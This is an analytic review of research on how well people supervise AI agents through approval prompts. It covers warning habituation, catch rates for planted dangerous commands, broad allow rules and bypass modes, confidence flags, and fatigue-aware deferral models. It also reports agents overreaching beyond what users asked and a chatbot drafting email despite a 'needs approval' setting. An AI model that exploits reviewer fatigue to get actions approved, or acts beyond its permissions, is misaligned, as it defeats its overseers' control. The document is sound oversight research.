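People can habituate to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they see all the time. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a notice showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue". A simulated browser warning replaced this notice either after the first picture, before the person had seen any notices, or after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

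In the fitted model, about 25% of people clicked through a request for their location when it came first, and about 46% did so after 14 notices. For a request to install a browser extension, the figures were 25% and 39%. Both requests closely resembled the score notice. The click-through rate did not change significantly for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros. The messages also differed in what they asked, so appearance may not explain the whole difference.

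This experiment also tested for ordinary tiredness, which should affect responses to anything on the screen, by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning. They responded about as quickly after 14 notices as at the beginning. The researchers caution that people could have been learning where to click or becoming absorbed in the task. A later paper, also titled *The Fog of Warnings*, adds two field experiments and an fMRI study, and reports that giving warnings a distinct appearance or mode of interaction limits the carry-over.

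Habituation carried over from earlier reminders weakens the evidence against desensitization in hospitals. The clinicians in Ancker's study received more than 4,000 reminders in a typical year, so they may already have been habituated to a new reminder in the same format on its first day. Its acceptance rate would then have started low, with little room to fall.

### Making people handle the decisive text

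A stronger remedy is to stop people from proceeding until they have done something with the key text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several versions of this in *Your Attention Please*. One required people to retype the key text, and another required them to sweep the mouse across it. Others made them wait while the text gradually appeared or while a highlight moved towards it. People could cancel without completing any of these steps.

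To create habituation, the researchers paid people to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, a line of text showed only how many boxes they had dismissed. After about 22 repetitions with the slower designs, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and highlighting the line in yellow on black raised this to 20% at most. With the designs that made people wait or interact with the text, between 44% and 74% followed it, and retyping the text produced the highest rate.

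The low figure for the ordinary dialog may not be due to habituation. The line had been useless more than 20 times in a row and the task rewarded speed, so participants had good reason to skip it. Forcing people to interact with the text works against both causes, because not reading it then saves them little time.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment and added groups with less exposure. With the ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. With the two designs that required people to interact with the changing text, the share did not fall. This is the best evidence here of a remedy that withstands repetition. However, it covers one short session, whereas the test of changing appearances lasted three weeks.

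The 2013 study also included two more realistic experiments, in which people who thought they were reviewing online games met a single dialog. In one, it asked to install software from either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". In the other, it asked for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. Counting the suspicious requests as harmful and the ordinary ones as acceptable gives these rates:

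| Request and dialog | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install software, ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% | 0.07 |
| Install software, retype the publisher | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Grant access, ordinary dialog | 49% | 43% | 0.17 |
| Grant access, retype the permission | 93% | 77% | 0.74 |

With the ordinary installation dialog, people refused the fake publisher hardly more often than the real one. Having to retype the publisher's name made them refuse the fake one more often, with little increase in refusals of the real one. When the dialog asked for access to files, retyping mostly made people more reluctant to proceed whether or not the request was suspicious, perhaps because it was a nuisance. Only 28 people saw the suspicious version with retyping, and the gain over the ordinary dialog was significant only when the researchers excluded people who had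 noticed the permission and granted it anyway.

Retyping was also the slowest design. Sweeping the mouse across the text took a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five seconds with practice, which was still three to four seconds longer than the ordinary dialog. For someone answering 200 prompts a day, the extra time adds up to between 10 and 13 minutes. Changing a dialog's appearance requires no extra action from the user, but highlighting alone did little for people who had already stopped reading.

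### Sorting alerts by severity

Severity tiers are meant to direct attention to the alerts that could prevent the most harm. They indicate how bad a problem would be, whereas graded alarms indicate how likely it is. The narrative review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists tiered alerts among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue and notes that single-site studies have found them feasible, though this doesn't show that clinicians read the top tier more closely.

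A high acceptance rate in the top tier of alerts wouldn't show that people read them either. If a hospital makes that tier a hard stop, which a prescriber can clear only by giving up one of the drugs, the acceptance rate will be 100% even if some prescribers don't read the alert. Tiers could then block the worst prescriptions without getting anyone to read alerts again.

A severity label does little good if too many alerts get the highest rating. The alerts that prescribers overrode 88% of the time were all rated "very severe", and half of them came from a single combination, two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together. The system also searched too wide a time interval for interacting drugs and didn't account for relevant test results, which added false alarms at the level where clinicians' trust mattered most.

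### Flags on an agent's actions

A confidence flag that appears often is also a repeated warning. In the earlier invented example, the system flagged 20 of every 100 actions. At 200 prompts a day, that would be 40 flags, over eight times as many as the permission warnings students saw each day in the field experiment. If wrong actions are rare and only 6% of flagged actions are wrong, reviewers will also have good reason to distrust the flag, and redesigning it won't change that.

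A flagged prompt that differs from an ordinary one only by a small label is much like the location request that followed 14 score notices. Because of carry-over, reviewers may dismiss it with the same movement they use for ordinary prompts, even the first time it appears. This is an inference from other tasks, because none of these studies tested people approving an agent's actions.

The most obvious difference is that an agent's actions vary. A doctor may see the same interaction alert for the same patient several times a year, while successive prompts from a coding agent can show a test run, a file edit and a network request. The permissions in the phone experiment also changed from app to app, and the catch rate still fell to 55% when the frame around them stayed the same, so new content might keep reviewers reading for longer but did not prevent the decline there. Varied commands also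 take more effort to read than a short list of permissions, which gives a busy reviewer another reason to skip them.

Clinical override rates are a poor guide to how often reviewers will wrongly approve an action. Doctors who override a drug alert are keeping a decision they have just made, and this can be an informed judgement because they often know things the system doesn't. Reviewers are judging a decision the agent made, and they may have to guess because they can know less than the agent about what the command will do. Unlike the students with risky apps, reviewers also sometimes discover the damage that a bad approval caused. This could slow habituation if the damage appears soon enough for them to connect it with the prompt.

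Requiring reviewers to interact with the text is harder to adapt to agent approvals than changing its colour. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues knew in advance which line mattered, because an installation dialog has only one field that identifies the publisher. In a shell command, the decisive part might be a file path, a server name or a single option. A designer would need a way to find it, such as the scores for individual arguments that Zhao and colleagues tested. If the scores pointed to the wrong part, the reviewer would waste time retyping something harmless. Even retyping the right part might not reveal the problem, since someone can accurately retype the name of a remote branch without knowing that a colleague still needs it.

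## How carefully people review agent actions

The share of approval prompts that people approve is the easiest measure of how carefully they review an agent's actions, but it is weak evidence on its own. If 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all actions, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

The share of prompts that people refuse depends on three things:

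share refused = share harmful × catch rate + share acceptable × false refusal rate

A 97% approval rate proves that people miss harmful actions only if more than 3% of the actions are harmful. If 1% are harmful, people who refuse 3% of prompts might be catching every harmful action and refusing about 2% of the acceptable ones, or catching none and refusing about 3% of the acceptable ones.

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It said that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but that a rate this high suggested many users click by reflex. A newer model that proposed fewer bad actions would also raise the approval rate, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful.

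Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan contains many decisions and so gives people more to object to. If a user objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, and rejected any plan containing such a step, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16) without reading any step more closely.

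People can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% when its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many of the rejected plans may therefore have been harmless ones that users wanted to change.

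### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Researchers need to know which actions are bad to measure a catch rate, and the surest way is to plant one. For the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

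Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text on the screen, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The margin of error from chance alone is about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

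The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because the catch rate was already low at the start. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or about 4%.

Some of the rest could still be habituation. Anthropic doesn't define "early", and Anderson and colleagues saw signs of habituation by the second exposure to a warning. Testers may also have brought habits from other tools. Some may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command or seen no reason to care, none of which requires repetition.

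The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may include more hasty people. As an invented example, say careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 4%, however long they have been working. If half of the early group but only one in 25 of the late group is careful, the catch rate falls from 17% to about 5% without anyone becoming less attentive. A difference that large between the groups seems unlikely, so fatigue probably contributed, but a smaller difference could explain part of the drop. Longer sessions may also have involved different tasks.

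The figures also don't show whether testers lost the ability to recognize a dangerous command or only became more inclined to approve. As a rough illustration, suppose the testers' false refusal rate early in a session was 3%, the refusal rate from ordinary Claude Code use. Their early sensitivity (d′) would then be about 0.93. If false refusals stayed at 3%, sensitivity would fall to 0.24 late in the session, not far above guessing. If false refusals fell to 0.5%, sensitivity would be unchanged and testers would only have become more inclined to approve.

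The test environment may have lowered the catch rate. Testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a dangerous command could do little harm in a study environment. A developer working on a production system has more reason to read commands carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual, and a command unrelated to the agent's work should have been easier to notice.

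It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article, but as paid developers in the chart caption quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic doesn't reproduce the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether the same people would have caught other kinds of harm, such as an upload to the wrong server.

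Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify making its own automatic check the default. Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The low human catch rate should be independently checked too.

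Anthropic doesn't mention a confidence flag on the prompts, so the experiment gives a baseline for ordinary prompts but doesn't show whether a flag would have raised it.

### Higher catch rates in smaller experiments

Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 20 of the 80 volunteers used a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 66 of 120 harmful requests and 110 of 120 acceptable ones.

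In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, travel, money and private data. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

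| | Anthropic | *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | Yan, approval of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 20 | 34 |
| Bad actions per person | 1 planted command | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |
| False refusal rate | Not reported | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′), from the overall rates | Unknown | 1.26 | 1.81 |

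The most important difference is probably how often people saw a bad action. In the two smaller experiments, 39% to 50% of all actions were bad, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one bad action, sometimes after dozens of routine prompts.

A reviewer who has a d′ of 1.26, expects one harmful action in 50 and considers both kinds of error equally bad would make the fewest errors by setting the response bias, c, at ln(49)/1.26, or about 3.1. That reviewer would catch fewer than 1% of harmful actions. Such a strong bias toward approval would be a mistake for commands that can destroy data, because missing a harmful one is far worse than refusing a safe one. Even so, a catch rate from a test in which half the actions are harmful can't be applied to ordinary work, where few are.

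Participants in the smaller experiments also had nothing to do except review, while a developer supervising an agent often has other work in progress. The participants using the conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds per decision, and Yan's group averaged about 8 seconds.

The overreach actions in Yan's study were mostly less serious than a destructive command, and some were arguably helpful. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the catch rate would have been 68%. Some approvals that look careless may therefore have come from people who welcomed help they hadn't requested.

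Other results suggest that people don't always apply their own standards when a prompt appears. Before the simulated day, participants said whether the assistant should take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. In the group that set standing rules, people later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions they had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one. They may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, or not have been thinking about their earlier answer.

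### What developers say about their reviewing

Surveys can show how people believe they handle prompts, but they can't measure catch rates. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests and could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

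Some 77% of respondents also said that they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention if people can recognize a risky request at a glance, but they may never look closely at routine-looking commands such as `python3 setup.py`.

People probably review agent actions less carefully than they report. If 48% of Anthropic's testers had read every command carefully and understood it, the testers should have caught well over 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The two samples differ, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported their habits, but self-reports can't replace measuring how many dangerous commands people catch.

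In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely to say they often approved at least one type without close review (61%, compared with 67% of other developers).

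Developers who knew about the risks also tended to review less carefully. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. A difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types.

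Some of these developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary, instead of relying on prompts. More than half of the sample said they worked this way. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than an error, because quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can also be reasonable. They didn't ask about standing rules that let actions through without a prompt. They hypothesize that people review less closely as prompts accumulate in a session, but leave this for future research because their one-off survey couldn't test it.

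Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it is equally possible that careful people read both diffs and approval prompts.

### How users avoid prompts

Many users reduce the number of prompts they see rather than read each one less closely. Claude Code users can write standing rules, choose "don't ask again", or switch to a bypass mode that removes all permission prompts.

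According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, and in the second, about a quarter of all users did. Either way, many people have given up the chance to catch a large class of harmful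 commands.

Removing prompts that a user would have approved anyway lowers their approval rate without changing their judgement, as with the hospital that retired irrelevant alerts. The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt, so someone who refuses 10% of the few prompts they see may exercise less control than someone who sees every action and refuses 3%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 user reports of damage to files, 80 of which involved automatic approval of the agent's actions. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk of damage, because they contain no count of the sessions in which it did no harm.

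Even when people can set rules in advance, they don't always use them to avoid prompts. In another of Yan's groups, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Claude Code users may be more willing to write permissive rules because they have already dealt with many prompts, whereas Yan's participants set their rules before seeing any. The four categories were also broad, which could have made a fixed answer seem risky.

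People in the group with rules got little protection from choosing "ask". When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (67%), compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Part of the gap arose because people with a "never" rule didn't see a prompt, which removed some likely refusals. But even with automatic blocks and approvals included, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in the group with rules. Yan added more people to this group after the random assignment, but the result was similar among those assigned at random. The experiment doesn't show why people approved more. Participants in every group felt highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much overreach they catch.

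Users may also have less control than their settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. They found that commercial products often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't fully control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had selected "Needs approval", so they couldn't review the action first. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

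### Labels on approval prompts

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested a confidence flag or a risk label on each approval prompt. Some users would like one, such as an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* who asked for clearer risk levels. But the experiments on approval prompts left out anything resembling a recommendation. Yan described each action neutrally to avoid encouraging automatic acceptance. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, even the most informative interface gave no verdict on whether an action broke the user's rules, because a verdict would have given people using that interface information that people using the others lacked.

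That interface still shows that the content of a prompt can affect decisions. It stated the consequence of each action and linked it to the evidence. The catch rate was 76%, compared with 45% for the conventional prompt, and the false refusal rate was 14%, compared with 8%. Sensitivity was also higher (about 1.77 versus 1.26), so the higher catch rate didn't come only from refusing more actions. People took twice as long, with a median of 33 seconds per decision. A confidence flag contains much less information and would take less time to read, but these results don't suggest that it would produce a similar gain.

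The closest test of labels used general security warnings. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email, with help from an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. One group saw a single disclaimer at the start, another saw a small reminder beside every response, and a third had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

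| Warning | People who noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder on every response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The interrupting alert is the closest to a low-confidence flag because it appeared only when something looked wrong, yet three-quarters of the people who got it reported nothing unusual. People counted as noticing if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked afterwards whether they had seen anything questionable, so the figures don't measure whether they refused a harmful action. Every task contained an attack, so the study also couldn't measure false alarms, and a warning that made people suspicious of everything would have scored well.

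The differences between the warnings are also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but list the numbers 183, 60 and 60 beside the results. If those are the group sizes, the gap between the reminder and the alert is three people. They also report that warnings often increased trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of transparency. If confidence flags had the same effect, people might check unflagged actions less closely.

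## How many flags a reviewer can use

No published study has tested confidence flags on approval prompts, so a designer deciding how many prompts to flag has to start with a calculation. Flagging more prompts marks more of the harmful actions, but each flag is less likely to be right, and when flags are frequent, most of them mark safe actions.

### A broad flag and a narrow flag

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a person answers a prompt for each one.

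| | Broad flag | Narrow flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Safe actions flagged | 98 | 10 |
| Predictive value | 14% | 50% |
| Assumed catch rate, flagged harm | 30% | 80% |
| Assumed catch rate, unflagged harm | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful actions caught | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The 5% matches the catch rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session. Reviewers who ignored the flags would catch 5% of all 20 harmful actions, or one. Reviewers who used the broad flag would catch 0.30 × 16 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.0, and those who used the narrow flag would catch 0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.5. The narrow flag does better even though it leaves ten harmful actions unmarked, compared with four for the broad flag.

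The earlier formula for two-level alarms applies here too. If the flag covers a share s of H harmful actions, and reviewers catch a share f of flagged harm and u of unflagged harm, it becomes

harmful actions caught = H × [u + s × (f − u)]

Suppose u is the same for both flags, and reviewers catch more flagged harm than unflagged harm. The narrow flag then wins when

(f_narrow − u) ÷ (f_broad − u) > s_broad ÷ s_narrow

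The left side is the improvement in scrutiny, here 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and the right side is the loss of coverage, here 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. If the broad flag's catch rate stays at 30%, reviewers catch more harm overall with the narrow flag as long as they catch more than 45% of the harm it marks. If the narrow flag's catch rate stays at 80%, they catch more with the broad flag once its catch rate exceeds about 52%. If they read flagged prompts equally carefully under both, they always catch more with the broad flag. The narrow flag is therefore better only if scrutiny drops enough when flags are more numerous and less often right.

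Alarm experiments give conflicting hints about the size of that drop. When 18% of plain alarms were true, students in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment answered 56% of the true ones, which would be just enough for the broad flag to do better. But people using Wiczorek and colleagues' three-level alarm answered only one in 34 alerts at its lowest level, which had the same predictive value. Neither result measures f, because answering an alarm is not the same as refusing an action.

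If both flags come from the same score with different thresholds, widening the narrow flag adds 94 flags but covers only six more harmful actions. About 6% of the added flags therefore mark real harm, compared with 14% for the broad flag overall. If reviewers refuse one in ten flagged safe actions, the broad flag also causes about ten needless refusals, while the narrow flag causes one.

A narrow flag might also make people more complacent about unflagged prompts. That hardly matters in this example, because a fall in u from 5% to zero would mean only 0.5 fewer catches. It would matter much more if reviewers still caught a good share of unflagged harm.

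### Rare harm is easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is one reason to expect better scrutiny under a narrow flag. In visual searches run by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later replications with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

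The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

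The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sensitivity calculated from these overall rates was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and the radiologists were more inclined to call a case normal in the clinic. But the settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. For example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that nobody's treatment depended on it.

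*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response bias towards answering "absent" rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The shift was considerably larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People approving an agent's actions rarely get such prompt feedback, so the rarity of harmful actions may affect them less, or could even have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, began to include milder cases in it. Deciding whether a command is harmful may be more like that sorting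 than like searching for a hidden letter. In more realistic searches, though, withholding feedback removed the bias towards "absent" without reliably reversing it.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the misses. In the experiment, 60 people each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T, which was present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering was associated with more misses and more false alarms. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, the target's rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

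Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect. Their experiment also relied on participants to report mind wandering and did not control when it happened, so it can't establish that mind wandering caused the misses. More misses and more false alarms should mean lower sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues did not find lower sensitivity on average. If mind wandering is the main cause, fewer prompts or a break may help reviewers more than a reminder to be cautious.

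Rare targets don't always cause more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

Harm is more common among flagged prompts. In the example, it makes up 2% of all prompts, 14% of those with the broad flag and 50% of those with the narrow one. But this difference alone doesn't justify the narrow flag. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of harm under the broad flag and 88% under the narrow one, the radiologists' rates in the clinic and the laboratory. They would catch 11.4 harmful actions with the broad flag and 9.3 with the narrow one. Even this comparison favours the narrow flag, because the 70% rate comes from a clinic where only 1% of cases were positive, far below the broad flag's 14%. The narrow flag therefore needs another advantage, such as saving the time and attention of people who, unlike radiologists,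 aren't paid to examine everything and would otherwise stop reading.

Each kind of harm can also be individually rare. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So a reviewer who regularly sees flags on doubtful file deletions may still miss a flagged command that uploads a password.

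### Turan's model of limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls as reviews accumulate. A program gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a person. The share it sends is the escalation rate. The chance that the person stops a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

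where load is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, has a reliability of 0.5 at the fiftieth, and stays at 0.2 from the sixty-fifth onwards.

With a higher escalation rate, fewer dangerous actions run unreviewed, but the reviewer is more tired when later ones arrive. Turan varied the risk threshold on a set of 125 actions and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether they ran unreviewed or the reviewer approved them.

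| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, reviewing everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, and the best escalation rate lets through about 35. In an earlier part of the analysis, where the reviewer is always right, the policy with the lowest loss escalates almost everything. Adding fatigue changes that, because reviewing a safe action now uses up capacity without preventing any harm.

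Better risk scores would help only slightly in this test. If the program sent the reviewer only the 83 dangerous actions, the formula implies that about 37% would still get through, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate of 64%, because the reviewer would still have more dangerous actions to judge than they can handle. Two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous because Turan chose hard cases, so the 64% rate is no guide to ordinary work.

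The fatigue is simulated, and Turan says that the benefit of reviewing less follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. The labels are one author's judgements. Three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, and their majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time. The "dangerous" group also includes 52 actions labelled as needing approval, some of which a careful person might rightly allow.

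It is especially generous to assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Turan accepts that real reviewers would miss more and defends only the shape of the curve.

The model also has no breaks, and applying it to the two flags shows how much that matters. Suppose that only flagged actions go to the reviewer, the rest run automatically, and harmful actions are spread evenly through the work. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives these numbers of harmful actions caught out of 20:

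| Actions sent to the reviewer | One long session | Five sessions with full recovery between them |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 114 with the broad flag | 8.2 | 16 |
| 20 with the narrow flag | 10 | 10 |

The narrow flag works better in one long session. Over five sessions, the broad flag works much better because it sends the reviewer about 23 actions per session, which is within their capacity. The best number of flags therefore depends on how many a person can review properly before resting, and on whether rest restores their attention. In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, a night's break restored only about half of the attention people had lost during the day.

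These gains also require that unflagged actions skip review. If the reviewer still sees all 1,000 prompts and the flag only marks some of them, every prompt adds to the load, and in Turan's model the reviewer would do no better than in the first row.

### Deferring to people who tire

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most methods for this assume that the person's accuracy never changes.

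Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption in a method called FALCON. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + exp[k × (n − m)])

Here n is the number of cases the expert has handled, m is the point of steepest decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. FALCON decides whether to defer based on both the current case and n. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct decision and penalties for using the expert more or less than the designer intended. It can therefore keep the expert fresh for later cases where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

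Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, measuring accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between the classifier and the expert. On a set with 100 categories of everyday images, FALCON scored 74.0 out of 100, compared with 71.0 for the best earlier method. On the other three sets it led by about 1 to 1.5 points. The advantage was larger when experts tired quickly. With fatigue patterns that the methods had not specifically trained on, FALCON led by 4.2 points for fast-tiring experts and 2.5 points for experts who stayed accurate.

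No people took part in these tests. In one check, Zhang and colleagues set a simulated expert's accuracy using a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. At any given level of fatigue, that expert is equally likely to get an easy case or a hard one wrong. Every case also adds the same fatigue, whereas a long shell script surely tires a reviewer more than `npm test`.

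*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead treats capacity as a quota. Its method, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly, giving more weight to costly errors. A solver then looks for the assignment that fits everyone's quota and has the most expected correct decisions.

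DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one scenario, where a missed fraud counted about 17 times as much as a false alarm, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 3.4 with DeCCaF and 4.0 with random assignment. In the scenario with the fewest alerts and the greatest difference between the costs of the two kinds of error, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

Choosing an alert threshold for fraud resembles choosing between a narrow and a broad flag. Only 1.1% of applications were fraudulent, but fraud made up about 11% of the alerts at a strict threshold and 6% at a looser one. The experiment can't show how people would respond to that difference, because Alves and colleagues simulated a new team of analysts for each scenario. The simulated analysts also don't tire, so the last case in a quota gets the same scrutiny as the first. A team supervising agents could use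 DeCCaF's approach to divide the prompts, but would still have to find out how large each person's quota should be.

### Measurements to replace the assumptions

Experiments with people could supply each of the numbers assumed above.

| Assumption | Measurement |
|---|---|
| 20 harmful actions in 1,000 | Have several qualified people independently label a random sample of all the agent's actions, including those that ran without a prompt |
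| The flags cover 16 or 10 harmful actions and mark 98 or 10 safe ones | Compare the flags with those labels |
| Reviewers catch 30% or 80% of flagged harm | Randomly assign reviewers to the broad or the narrow flag and plant known harmful actions among the flagged prompts |
| Reviewers catch 5% of unflagged harm under either flag | Plant harmful actions among the unflagged prompts of both groups |
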